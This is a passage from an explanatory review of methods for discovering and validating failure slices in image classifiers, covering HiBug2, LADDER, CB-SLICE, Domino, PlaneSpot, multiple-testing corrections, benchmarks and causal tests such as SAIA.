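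HiBug2's attributes cover the main object (its shape, colour or pose), the background (the setting and any distracting objects) and the image as a whole (its sharpness, noise or lighting). An earlier version, HiBug, mostly described the main object. For a photograph of a van, it produced tags such as "color: white". HiBug2 also recorded whether the van was damaged, how much of it was visible, how cluttered the background was and how sharp the picture was.

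GPT drafts a list of tags for each attribute before it sees the data, then adds missing tags based on a sample of the images. This keeps the tags consistent. In contrast, HiBug's tags for a person's age included "young", "teens" and "12", so two people of the same age could end up in different slices.

Finally, GPT-4V tags each image with all its attributes in about six seconds. With 50 queries running in parallel, HiBug2 needs about half an hour for 10,000 images, and tagging accounts for more than 95% of that time.

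### Searching the combinations

A slice in HiBug2 is a combination of tags from different attributes, such as "white, sitting, indoors". With *n* attributes of up to *m* tags each, the number of combinations of *k* tags is at most

C(n, k) · mᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attributes out of *n*. Suppose there are 30 attributes with four tags each. That gives 120 single tags, 6,960 pairs, 259,840 triples and about 7 million combinations of four. Checking all the combinations of four against 4,250 images, one image at a time, would take about 30 billion comparisons.

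HiBug2 cuts this down by using the number of images in each slice. Adding a tag to a slice never increases that number, but it can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose a classifier recognises 180 of 200 white teddy bears, or 90%. If 20 of the 200 are sitting and the classifier recognises only ten of those, its accuracy is 50% on "white, sitting" and 94% on the other white bears. A search that dropped "white" because its accuracy looked good would never reach the failure.

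HiBug2 does, however, discard any slice with fewer than ten images, along with every combination that narrows it further. This is safe because those combinations cannot have ten images either. In the example with 30 attributes, if only six bears are blue, discarding "blue" also removes 6,496 triples and 233,856 combinations of four.

To make the most of this rule, HiBug2 searches breadth-first, finishing all single tags before starting on pairs, and all pairs before triples. It builds each new candidate by intersecting two surviving slices that differ in only one tag. For example, it combines "white, sitting" and "white, indoors" into "white, sitting, indoors". It would not combine them if either pair had too few images.

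For slices with three attributes, this search was about 115 times as fast as checking every combination against the data, and for four attributes it was about 510 times as fast. Chen and colleagues also timed a breadth-first search without pruning or intersection. HiBug2 was 12 times as fast as that search for three attributes and 7 times as fast for four, so with four attributes most of the speed-up comes from the breadth-first search itself. In the half-hour run, everything except tagging takes at most a minute and a half, but a search 115 times slower could take up to three hours.

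A last step removes slices on which the classifier does better than on the broader slice they came from, because the extra tag then doesn't explain the errors. The tagging and the search don't depend on the classifier, so a developer comparing two classifiers can tag the images once and measure both on the same slices.

### Three classifiers on five kinds of bear

Chen and colleagues tried HiBug2 on five bear classes from ImageNet, including the teddy bear. They trained a ResNet-18 on 500 images per class and searched for slices in another 850 per class. They also tested two image–text models, CLIP and BLIP, which classified the images by comparing them with the class names. A failure slice had to combine three attributes and have accuracy more than 20 points below the model's overall accuracy. HiBug2 found 1,086 such slices for ResNet-18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP.

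One of ResNet-18's slices contains white teddy bears that aren't holding anything, which the model tends to confuse with polar bears. CLIP and BLIP also appear to rely on colour. BLIP misclassifies most of the black bears whose fur looks brown, and it tends to label black bears as sloth bears when the picture includes a man-made object, such as a zoo fence.

There are far more slices than separate faults. With 30 attributes, every image belongs to 4,060 three-tag combinations, so one weakness can produce many overlapping slices. Some of the smallest slices may also be due to sampling chance. Chen and colleagues checked for overlap by training the ResNet-18 further on 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears. Accuracy rose from 50% to 87.5% on that slice and from 84.0% to 86.2% on slices that shared one of the two tags, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on unrelated slices. They conclude that slices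 are not distinct bugs, and suggest that the drop on unrelated slices came from overfitting to the 20 images.

The counts also don't show that transformers have fewer weaknesses than convolutional models. The CLIP model tested here uses ViT-H-14, a very large vision transformer pre-trained on image–text pairs from the web, whereas the ResNet-18 is small and was trained on 500 images per class. Size alone can have a large effect. When Chen and colleagues ran HiBug2 on four sizes of RTMPose, a model that locates people's joints, it found 11,357 failure slices for the smallest and 2,053 for the largest. The bear models' worst slices overlapped by only 31%, so they did fail in different places, but their training differed as much as their architecture.

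The repair test measured whether the slices help to improve the model. HiBug2 tagged a separate pool of images and picked 500 that matched the slices with the lowest accuracy. Adding them to the training data raised the ResNet-18's accuracy on a held-out test set from 78.0% to 83.9%, averaged over five runs. Adding 500 random images raised it to 81.7%, so 3.7 of the 5.9 points came from having more data. The older HiBug reached 83.2%. Targeting helped more in an object detection test, where random images raised the score from 0.651 to 0.655 and HiBug2's selection raised it to 0.683.

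### When the tags are wrong

GPT sometimes assigns the wrong tag. Chen and colleagues argue that a few mistakes are unlikely to change a slice's average accuracy much. This is reasonable for a slice of 500 images, but in a slice of ten, two wrongly tagged images can shift accuracy by 20 points. GPT may also mistag the same images that the classifier gets wrong, since dark or half-hidden objects are hard for both models.

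*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses attributes that safety experts choose in advance, based on the conditions in which the system has to work. For a pedestrian detector, the attributes might include a person's age, the colour of their clothing and how much of them is hidden. CLIP tags the images with these attributes, which takes less computation than using GPT, and a search algorithm for tables finds the combinations on which the model performs poorly. The method also corrects for wrong tags.

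Suppose that a classifier fails on 50% of people with hats and 4% of people without. CLIP's "hat" tag is right 60% of the time and its "no hat" tag 98% of the time. The images tagged "hat" then have an error rate of 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 4% = 31.6%, which makes the failure look much milder than it is. Those tagged "no hat" have an error rate of 4.9%. If *a* and *b* are the error rates of the images with and without the tag, and *p* and *q* are the shares of "hat" and "no hat" tags that are right, the true error rate on hats is

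(a · q − b · (1 − p)) / (p + q − 1)

Here that is (0.316 × 0.98 − 0.0492 × 0.4) / 0.58, or 50%. When p + q is close to 1, the tag contains almost no information about hats, and the method discards the slice as invalid. People check 60 images per attribute to estimate *p* and *q*.

The formula assumes the classifier is no more likely to fail on wrongly tagged images than on other images of the same kind. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this does not always hold. They derived extra terms to account for the difference but left them out in practice because estimating them would take too much manual labelling.

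Gannamaneni and colleagues tested the method on a ViT-B pre-trained on the larger version of ImageNet, using the 202,599 portraits in CelebA. The model correctly recognised that the picture showed a person in 94.4% of cases. The seven weakest slices all involved hats. The model often labelled these pictures "artifact", probably because it treated the hat as the main object. The researchers used CelebA's own labels for hats and other attributes to calculate the true error rates. For women in hats, the true rate was 69%, compared with 38% according to CLIP's tags and 61% after the correction.

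Across the seven slices, the correction reduced the average gap between the estimated and true error rates from 16 points to 10. The corrected estimates were too high for six of the slices, including by 18 points for people in hats without a beard. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating a weakness is safer than underestimating it. Without the correction, the top slice was a false result, people in hats with pale skin. CLIP tags pale skin badly.

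### Taking the attributes from sentences

HiBug2 and the method by Gannamaneni and colleagues both need a finished list of attributes. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2025) object in *LADDER* that such a list restricts what a search can find. In the 2024 preprint, they also criticise clustering for producing incoherent slices. Their method draws ideas from ordinary sentences, such as image captions or radiology reports.

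LADDER maps the classifier's internal features into an embedding space shared with text. It then retrieves sentences that reflect the difference between the images the classifier got right and those it got wrong. A language model reads these sentences and proposes hypotheses about the cause of the errors. In a classifier of landbirds and waterbirds, for instance, the sentences retrieved for waterbirds might often mention lakes and beaches. The language model could then suggest that the classifier relies on water in the background. LADDER tests this by using text embeddings to estimate which images show water, then comparing the classifier's accuracy on images with and without it.

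The same estimates serve as pseudo-labels, which are labels assigned by a model rather than a person. LADDER uses them to build a training set in which, for example, waterbirds appear equally often on land and on water. It then retrains only the classifier's last layer. This takes little compute, but it can help only if the features still contain enough information about the bird itself.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LADDER on three datasets of ordinary photographs and three of medical images, using more than 200 classifiers and four language models. They report that it consistently outperformed existing methods. LADDER found similar biases in ResNet-50 and ViT classifiers, which is expected if the biases come from the training data. The main repair results, which measure accuracy on the worst group, are for ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B5. Both are convolutional, so these results do not show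 whether retraining the last layer works equally well for a vision transformer.

*What could go wrong?* (Csurka, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) also chooses from a set of sentences, but it clusters the images first. It doesn't need correct labels, because it can separate easy images from hard ones by the model's confidence. It clusters the two groups separately in a CLIP-type embedding space, pairs each hard cluster with the nearest easy one, and selects sentences that fit the hard cluster better. For example, if both clusters show acoustic guitars but only those in the hard cluster are on a stage, it would select a sentence that mentions the stage. Domino makes a similar comparison, but against the average of the whole class.

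Contrasting with the nearest cluster can also hide a cause of failure. Csurka and colleagues tested a ConvNeXt model trained on clear daytime pictures to label every pixel of a street scene. It did poorly at night, but the nearest easy clusters also contained night scenes. The comparison therefore cancelled out "night" and produced descriptions such as fog and rain, which lowered performance too little to count. Describing the hard clusters without any contrast did identify night. The contrast methods found it too when Csurka and colleagues separated easy and hard images by the model's actual performance instead of its confidence.

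They also ran the method on ResNet-50, ViT-B and EfficientNet-B1, analysing each ImageNet class separately. One of the conditions they found for EfficientNet on acoustic guitars was a stage. They give examples from individual models but do not compare the failures of convolutional models and transformers.

Medical images often already come with text. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* describes a slice of chest X-rays by finding words that are more common in the reports and scanner records of misclassified X-rays than in those of correctly classified X-rays of the same class. The researchers planted three kinds of failure in ResNet-18 classifiers and repeated each experiment 100 times. For a failure linked to medical devices, the most distinctive words included "tube" and "line". For a failure on frontal X-rays, the most distinctive word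 was "portable", because portable machines take frontal X-rays.

Adding scanner records to the images raised precision-at-10 from 57% to 64% for the spurious correlation and from 62% to 76% for the rare subgroup. Records alone reached 91% for the rare subgroup, but this was an easy case because the subgroup consisted of side views and the records include the direction of view. With noisy labels, only half of the combinations of images, reports and records beat the 67% baseline, which was the share of all misclassified films that had the planted attribute. Records alone scored 36%, and more than half of those runs produced no valid slice.

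### Concepts inside the classifier

All of these methods describe the images with a separate model. CB-SLICE, by Konforti and colleagues, instead uses the concepts inside a concept bottleneck model. In such a model, an encoder turns the image into a probability for each named concept, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and a predictor computes the class from those probabilities alone. A user can therefore change one concept by hand and see how the prediction changes.

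CB-SLICE uses such changes to find the concepts that matter most to the errors. For each misclassified image, concept *i* gets the score

(1 − ĉᵢ) · KL(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ · KL(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ)

Here ĉᵢ is the probability that the encoder assigns to the concept, and ŷ is the predicted distribution over classes. The model would predict the distribution ŷ₀ if the concept were absent and ŷ₁ if it were present. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ.

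Suppose a model gives a landbird an 80% chance of being a waterbird and is 80% sure it is medium-sized. If marking medium size as absent lowers the chance of "waterbird" to 30% and marking it as present raises it to 90%, the concept's score is 0.2 × 0.583 + 0.8 × 0.037 = 0.146. A concept that can only move the prediction between 79% and 81% scores about 0.0003. CB-SLICE averages each concept's scores over the errors in each class and keeps the highest-scoring concepts.

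CB-SLICE then clusters the misclassified images by the encoder's raw outputs for those concepts, using a mixture model like Domino's. Two extra terms favor clusters whose images share the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. To name a cluster, CB-SLICE changes the concepts again and picks those that most affect which cluster an image belongs to.

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with known failure slices. In Waterbirds, the slices are landbirds in front of water and waterbirds in front of land. In CelebA, they are blond men and women with heavy makeup, and in MetaShift they are cats outdoors and dogs indoors. In MNIST-Sum, the model has to add two handwritten digits. Most pairs of ones in the training data are red, so those in other colours form a slice, and pairs of twos are rare.

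The table gives results for concept bottleneck models whose two parts were trained together. The first figure in each cell is precision-at-10, and the second is the share of the whole discovered slice that belongs to the known slice.

| Dataset | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62% / 24% | 25% / 25% | 83% / 76% |
| CelebA | 64% / 53% | 40% / 39% | 84% / 66% |
| MetaShift | 86% / 40% | 50% / 44% | 91% / 86% |
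| MNIST-Sum | 41% / 2% | 50% / 56% | 100% / 95% |

HiBug2's two figures are similar on every dataset, presumably because it doesn't rank the images within a slice, so its "top ten" are arbitrary. The second figure is therefore a fairer measure of HiBug2. By that measure, HiBug2 is about as good as Domino on Waterbirds and MetaShift, worse on CelebA and far better on MNIST-Sum, so naming attributes first does not reliably give purer slices than clustering.

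CB-SLICE has the highest figures throughout, but the tests suit it because, in each dataset, the concepts the model learned include the attributes that define the known slices, such as the background in Waterbirds and the colour red in MNIST-Sum. The tests don't measure how well it works when the relevant concept is missing. Konforti and colleagues used a ResNet-18 encoder and report only one alternative, DenseNet-121, which is also convolutional.

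The explanations are more detailed than a caption. In one Waterbirds slice, the model misclassified landbirds as waterbirds because it misidentified them as medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds. The model correctly classified around 80% of landbirds in front of water, so the background alone does not explain its errors.

CB-SLICE can also show which part of the model causes an error. In one MNIST-Sum slice, the encoder misread the 3 on the right as a 2, so the model predicted 5 instead of 6. In a CelebA slice of blond men without big noses, the encoder recognised the concepts correctly but the predictor got the class wrong. Only about 1.5% of the men had that combination, compared with about 22% of the women. More varied examples of handwritten threes might fix the first problem, while the second needs more photographs of blond men.

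### Attributes that nobody names

All the methods in this section can describe a failure only in words that a person or a model has supplied, so the choice of words affects which failures they find. Csurka and colleagues used two lists of sentences to describe the failures of one street-scene model on the same images. With 148 sentences they had written themselves, the conditions that lowered performance included night, dusk, fog and rain. With sentences made from the dataset's 74 object names, the only ones found were tunnels, bridges, traffic lights, buses and snow. The second list missed the failures at night because it had no sentence for night.

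One remedy is to generate many attributes, including some that look irrelevant, and let the search discard those unrelated to errors, as Chen and colleagues do. The presence of man-made objects seemed an unlikely attribute for bears, but it revealed that BLIP had trouble with zoo fences. HiBug2 can also propose failure slices that are missing from the validation data, either by replacing a tag in a known slice with a similar one or by prompting GPT for difficult combinations. On the bears, ResNet-18's accuracy was 7.6% lower on the slices from replacement and 18.4% lower on the slices from GPT. Both methods only recombine existing tags, so they cannot reveal an attribute that GPT never listed.

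Longer lists also bring in noise. When Csurka and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write about 1,000 sentences on street scenes, it produced near-duplicates such as "mesmerizing moonlight" and "enigmatic night", and conditions such as "pajama weather". They suggest captioning all the images and adding the captions to the list, but consider this too resource-intensive for large collections. LADDER avoids a fixed list of attributes, but it depends on captions or reports, and a caption writer may not mention that a picture is slightly blurred. It can partly compensate for this by giving the language model records of how the images were processed, which may reveal a cause that isn't visible in the pictures.

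Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that CB-SLICE may work less well without complete and accurate concept labels. For the MetaShift test, they added automatically generated concepts to the indoor and outdoor labels, but they leave the problem of noisy or incomplete labels to future work. Another objection is that CB-SLICE requires training a special model. They reply that developers increasingly train separate models to analyse their data, and that a concept bottleneck can be added on top of an existing network.

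Gannamaneni and colleagues accept that their method finds weaknesses only in the attributes the experts chose, and that clustering could find more novel ones. But they object that a developer can't act on a cluster without knowing what it contains. When they ran Domino on the same ViT and portraits, its top slice contained 64% of all the pictures in which the model had missed a person, which is too broad a group to have one cause. Jain and colleagues' method produced the description "wearing hat", but not the combinations with other attributes, such as women in hats, on which the model did worst. Gannamaneni and colleagues suggest that clustering methods with better descriptions could complement their own.

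## How to tell whether a discovered slice is real

Suppose a search returns a set of misclassified cars with the description "cars in snow". Three things must be true for this to be a real slice, and each needs its own test. The classifier must do badly on other photographs of cars in snow, not only on those the search picked out. The photographs in the set must have snow in common. And the errors must be caused by the snow rather than by something that often comes with it, such as low winter sun.

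Low accuracy on a discovered slice can mislead because search methods look for errors. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) give the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. If a search returns only the 10% that the classifier got wrong, the set is coherent, since every image shows zebras with people, and accuracy on it is zero, but "zebras with people" is not a failure slice.

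### False slices that arise by chance

A method that ignores errors when it forms its sets can still go wrong if it forms enough of them. Take a model that is 80% accurate on every kind of image and so has no failure slices. The chance that it gets five or fewer right in a random set of ten, for an accuracy below 60%, is

Σₖ C(10, k) · 0.8ᵏ · 0.2¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.033, with k running from 0 to 5

A search through 10,000 such sets will therefore return about 330 false slices on average. Overlap between the sets doesn't change this average, but the same few images, misclassified by chance, can produce many false slices with different names.

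These numbers are close to real practice. HiBug2's test on bears used the same minimum of ten images and the same 20-point gap. It doesn't follow that most of its slices were false, because larger sets rarely fall that low by chance:

| Images in each set | Chance of accuracy below 60% | False slices among 10,000 sets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3% | 330 |
| 20 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 50 | 0.03% | 3 |

The simplest remedy is a minimum slice size, which HiBug2 uses. CB-SLICE (Konforti et al.) instead applies a gradual penalty, multiplying a slice's ranking score by 1 − exp(−N/τ), where N is the slice's size and τ is a constant the user sets. A slice of size τ keeps 63% of its score, and one a tenth as large keeps less than 10%. But a high minimum also removes small failures that are real. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a minimum of 50 would exclude every slice that covers only part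 of a single class.

Another remedy is to require stronger evidence when testing more sets. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 10,000 sets and a 5% acceptable risk of even one false slice, a result counts only if chance would produce it at most 0.0005% of the time. A set of ten images then qualifies only if the model gets at least nine wrong, and a set of 50 only if it gets at least 25 wrong.

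The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false slices among those reported. It sorts the sets by the probability that chance would produce a result as bad as theirs, from lowest to highest. With 10,000 sets and a limit of 5%, it finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th probability is at most 5% × *k*/10,000, and accepts the first *k* sets. If 400 sets have a probability of 0.2% or less, all 400 pass, and no more than about 20 of them should be false.

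Slice Finder, an early method for data in tables, used significance tests during its search, according to *CASPER* (2026). *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a recent method for images that tests for a trend instead of a low average. The method looks for failures of object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. Language models generate hypotheses such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and a vision-language model scores how well each object fits, from 0 to 1. If the hypothesis describes a real failure, errors should become more common as the score rises.

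GH-ESD takes the objects that score above 0.5, sorts them and fits a line to the errors within a moving window. It discards windows with fewer than five objects and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. It accepted "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" and rejected very distant cars, which showed no consistent trend. It had too few examples of cars mostly hidden by trees to decide.

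Chance can produce a steep slope, because each window contains only five objects and the method takes the steepest of many windows. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance test. It did about as well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.78 compared with 0.77, and the result remained stable under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

On a benchmark of expert-defined slices, GH-ESD returned 102 slices, and a language model judged that 74% of them matched an expert-defined slice. HiBug2 returned 3,666, of which 36% matched. GH-ESD also recovered more of the expert-defined slices (90% compared with 71%). But accidental slices are less of a problem on this benchmark than in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues replaced every prediction outside the defined slices with the correct answer, which removed the stray errors that produce them.

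### Why the search needs a second set of images

When a method chooses images partly because the classifier got them wrong, as Domino and Spotlight do, its slices need to be tested on images that the search has not used. A minimum size or a correction is not enough, because the calculations above assume that an image's place in a slice does not depend on whether the classifier got it right.

The methods search images held out from training, but the images used to find a slice can't then be used to confirm it. If a developer retests the 330 false slices on ten new images each, about 11 will fall below 60% accuracy again. With 50 new images each, probably none will. The larger test also keeps more of the real slices. A slice with a true accuracy of 50% falls below 60% in 62% of tests with ten new images and in 90% of tests with 50.

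The developer has to choose the new images without using the classifier's predictions. Domino's mixture model uses those predictions when it assigns images to groups, so choosing the new images with that model would favour errors again.

*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) follows a strict version of this procedure. The researchers fixed the rules defining each slice on validation data before turning to the test set, and kept the true group labels sealed until the held-out evaluation was over. Their classifiers were right on 76.3% of images on average and on 57.3% in the worst group. The CLIP-based search used a measure of information rather than errors, and the classifiers were right on 98.8% of the test images in the slice it found.

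### The Domino benchmark

A method has to find real slices as well as avoid false ones. Researchers usually measure this by planting failures and checking whether the method finds them. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 such test cases for Domino. Each includes a dataset, a model trained on it, and labels for at least one slice on which the model's accuracy is at least ten points lower than elsewhere.

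| Data | Rare subgroup | Spurious correlation | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CelebA and ImageNet) | 177 | 520 | 287 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 |
| EEG (brain-wave) recordings | 10 | 10 | 10 |

To plant a rare subgroup, they reduced a subclass to 1% to 10% of its class. For a spurious correlation, they sampled the data so that the label and another attribute had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8. For noisy labels, they mislabeled 1% to 30% of a subclass. They then trained a new network on each dataset, always using a ResNet-18 for photographs and X-rays.

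A trained network may also have weaknesses that nobody planted, and a method that finds one of those instead gets no credit. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore added about 1,600 test cases with simulated models, which are random predictions with chosen error rates rather than the output of a network. For photographs, the simulated model is right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% of the time outside it, and the errors outside are scattered at random.

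Each method searches the validation images for slices, and the researchers then apply those slices to separate test images. The score is again the precision-at-10 of the discovered slice that best matches the planted one. Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, its average precision-at-10 was 0.639, about twice that of George, the next-best method, even though both used the same embeddings.

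Domino did worse than a much simpler method on spurious correlations in photographs, which make up more than half of the photograph test cases. The simpler method sorts images by true and predicted label, as in a confusion matrix. For a necktie detector, it would return four sets: ties found, ties missed, false alarms, and people correctly labelled as having no tie. If the detector relies on eyeglasses, the false alarms will mostly be people with glasses, so finding them doesn't require clustering. Eyuboglu and colleagues conclude that inspecting the confusion matrix may be enough when the correlation is strong.

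The results for embeddings are also mixed. With simulated models, CLIP gave an average precision-at-10 of 0.570 on photographs, nine points higher than BiT, which learned from images alone. With trained models, the two did not differ. Embeddings trained on X-rays and their reports also scored higher than BiT with simulated models, 0.765 to 0.695. So the evidence that learning from text helps find slices comes mainly from simulated errors. When Domino described slices of photographs, it ranked the correct name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice, and in the top ten in 49% to 57%.

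The researchers define planted slices with existing labels, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a method finds failures that nobody has thought to label. It also can't measure how often a method reports false slices in trained models, because a discovered slice that doesn't match the planted one may be a real weakness. A method that finds a failure created by removing 95% of a subclass may do worse on failures that arise naturally. The image models were all ResNet-18s, so the benchmark doesn't show whether slices are harder to find in a vision transformer.

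### SpotCheck and PlaneSpot

Plumb and colleagues built the SpotCheck benchmark so that they would know every failure slice, which they call a blindspot. It consists of artificial pictures of squares, circles, rectangles and text in varying colours, sizes and textures. The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks to detect squares. To create a blindspot, such as pictures containing both a square and a circle, they gave every training image in it the wrong label. The trained networks were about 99% accurate outside the blindspots and almost 0% accurate inside them, so few other failures were possible.

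SpotCheck measures false slices as well as missed blindspots. A discovered slice belongs to a blindspot if at least 80% of the slice's images come from that blindspot. A method finds a blindspot if the slices belonging to it together cover at least 80% of its images. The discovery rate is the share of blindspots found, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned slices that belong to no blindspot.

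Plumb and colleagues also introduced a search method, PlaneSpot. It compresses the classifier's own features to two numbers per image, adds the classifier's confidence as a third, and clusters the images with a mixture model. It ranks the clusters by their error rate times their number of errors, so a tiny cluster of errors doesn't automatically come first. They compared it with Domino, Spotlight and Barlow, a method based on decision trees:

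| Method | Discovery rate, artificial pictures | False discovery rate, artificial pictures | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

The false discovery rates are probably too low, because they leave out every test in which a method found no blindspot and count only the top-ranked slices in the others.

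The last column comes from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, where the planted blindspots were groups such as "zebras" and "elephants with people". All four methods did much worse there, although Plumb and colleagues had lowered both thresholds to 50%. Planting was also less reliable, and the network learned all the intended blindspots in only 65 of 90 attempts. There is no false discovery rate for photographs because the network may also have had blindspots that nobody planted.

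The ranking of the methods also changed, with Domino overtaking Spotlight. Part of the reason is Domino's CLIP embedding, which probably suits photographs better than drawings of squares. PlaneSpot came first on both kinds of image using the classifier's own features, which had done badly in the tests by Eyuboglu and colleagues. The best embedding therefore seems to depend on the search algorithm and the data.

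All the methods found a smaller share of the blindspots when a network had two or three instead of one, often because they merged separate blindspots into a single slice. Narrowly defined blindspots were also harder to find for every method except Spotlight, and on photographs they were harder for all four methods, including Spotlight. The Domino benchmark mostly tests one planted failure at a time, so Plumb and colleagues warn that it may make the methods look better than they are.

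### Descriptions tested on new photographs

Naturally occurring failures come with no list of correct slices to check against, but a developer can still collect new images that fit a slice's description and count the errors. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) tested Domino this way on six ImageNet classes, including bananas, brooms and lemons. The researchers ran Domino on a ResNet-50 and on the vision transformer ViT-H/14, and took five descriptions per class. They then searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, and checked the first 50 photographs that fitted each description.

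They tried two ways of writing the descriptions. One filled in templates and the other used an image-captioning model. About 62% of the descriptions from templates and 33% of those from the captioning model made no sense or didn't mention the class. The researchers left these out. The table shows how often the classifiers failed on photographs that matched the rest:

| Photographs | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
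|---|---|---|
| Any photo of the class from the web | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino's slices, template descriptions | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino's slices, captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| Slices found by people using AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Domino's slices are harder than ordinary web photographs of the same classes, but the average gap is smaller than the ten points that Eyuboglu and colleagues require of a failure slice. One slice description, "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", is clear, but the ViT failed on only 10% of the new photographs that matched it.

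AdaVision, which the same paper introduces, did better because a person tries a description, sees how the classifier does on new photographs and refines the description. The users worked only with the ViT, but the slices they found were also hard for the ResNet-50, so the two models share at least some weaknesses.

The comparison is rather unfair to Domino, because the ViT failed on only about 11% of the 50 validation images per class, which left about six errors per class in which to find slices. Anyone who runs slice discovery on the ImageNet validation set with a strong classifier will have the same problem.

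Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can describe the slices correctly. They recruited 15 computer science students with some machine learning experience. The model was a ResNet-18 trained on COCO photographs, with no planted failures, and the slices contained photographs of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli. Domino, PlaneSpot and a naive baseline, which selected the model's errors at random, supplied 20 slices each.

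Each student saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, the screen showed 20 photographs with the errors marked in red, and the student wrote down what kind of picture the model had trouble with. Three students described each slice, which gave 180 guesses.

To check a guess, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by how well they matched the guess, then picked out up to 40 that did match. They compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 photographs closest to the plain name of the object. A guess counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower on the matching photographs. The researchers found enough matching photographs (at least 15) for 136 of the guesses.

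Overall, 51% of these guesses were correct. The rate was 73% for Domino's slices, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for the baseline of random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the baseline was statistically significant. The baseline's 35% is high for pictures with no intended theme, perhaps because people can guess what makes an object hard to recognise from almost any handful of errors.

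The percentages depend on how the researchers chose the comparison photographs. CLIP tends to pick clear views, and the model recognised 88% of the broccoli in CLIP's top 100 but only 58% of all the broccoli. Johnson and colleagues therefore repeated the check in two other ways. In one, they compared the matching photographs with the whole class. In the other, they made the same comparison but ranked photographs by how much better they fitted the guess than the plain name of the object.

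| Slices from | Original check | Compared with whole class | Different ranking as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |

The order stays the same, so the evidence that Domino helps is better than the evidence for any particular success rate.

The study also measured coherence by asking the students to mark which of the 20 photographs matched their description. The average was about 13 for both Domino and PlaneSpot, and 8.8 for the random errors. But within the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, a higher count did not make a guess more likely to be right. When at least 15 photographs matched, 60% of the guesses were correct, compared with 61% overall. We would expect this from the zebra example, since a search can pick the errors out of a group on which the model does well. So a benchmark can't use coherence as a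 substitute for accuracy on new images.

Students often disagreed about what a slice showed. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three gave different descriptions. A developer who relies on one person's description of a slice may collect the wrong photographs to fix the classifier's errors.

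Automatic tags would make such checks less work, but Gannamaneni and colleagues note that CLIP tags people less accurately in street scenes than in celebrity portraits, because pedestrians are often partly hidden, poorly lit or in complicated poses.

### Tests of cause

More photographs of cars in snow can show that a classifier does badly in snow, but not that snow is the cause, because the new photographs may have the same low sun as the old ones. *VISLIX* (2025), a tool for inspecting slices, has this limitation. In one trial, an expert noticed snow in some of the pictures that a car detector had processed and used text queries to gather a slice of snowy pictures. This tests whether snow is associated with errors, but the lighting and traffic may also differ.

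Retraining gives slightly stronger evidence. The AdaVision study trained the ViT further on 20 photographs from each of the 30 slices that users had found. Accuracy on other photographs from those slices rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, compared with 82.5% after training on the same number of ordinary photographs of the six classes. The study also tested related subjects such as consommé, because the ViT had often given that label to lemons next to tea. Accuracy on these subjects did not fall. The slices are therefore real enough to repair, but the improvement could come from any feature the photographs in a slice share, whether or not the description mentions it.

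A direct test changes only the suspected cause. Suppose a classifier misses a car in a snowy photograph taken in low sun. If it recognises the car once a developer edits out the snow, the low sun cannot fully explain the error. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a system that automates this kind of experiment. It uses a language model that can query a classifier, generate pictures and edit existing ones. It might change the colour of a suit and measure how the classifier's score for "suit" changes.

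SAIA tests its explanation on new pictures. A second copy of the language model writes prompts for two sets of pictures, and an image generator produces them. Both sets show the object, but only one includes the suspected attribute. If the classifier's average scores for the two sets are too close, SAIA revises the explanation and tests again, for up to ten rounds in total. In one case, its first explanation was that a classifier relied on educational settings to recognise teddy bears. SAIA revised this because the highest scores came from pictures of children interacting with the bear.

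Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with 18 types of planted dependencies, and its explanations improved with repeated checking. Like other planted failures, these dependencies are artificial. Each model combines an ordinary object detector with a second detector that lowers the score when some attribute, such as a beach behind a bird, is missing. On models without planted dependencies, SAIA found that CLIP's vision transformer recognises teachers partly by the classroom behind them, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

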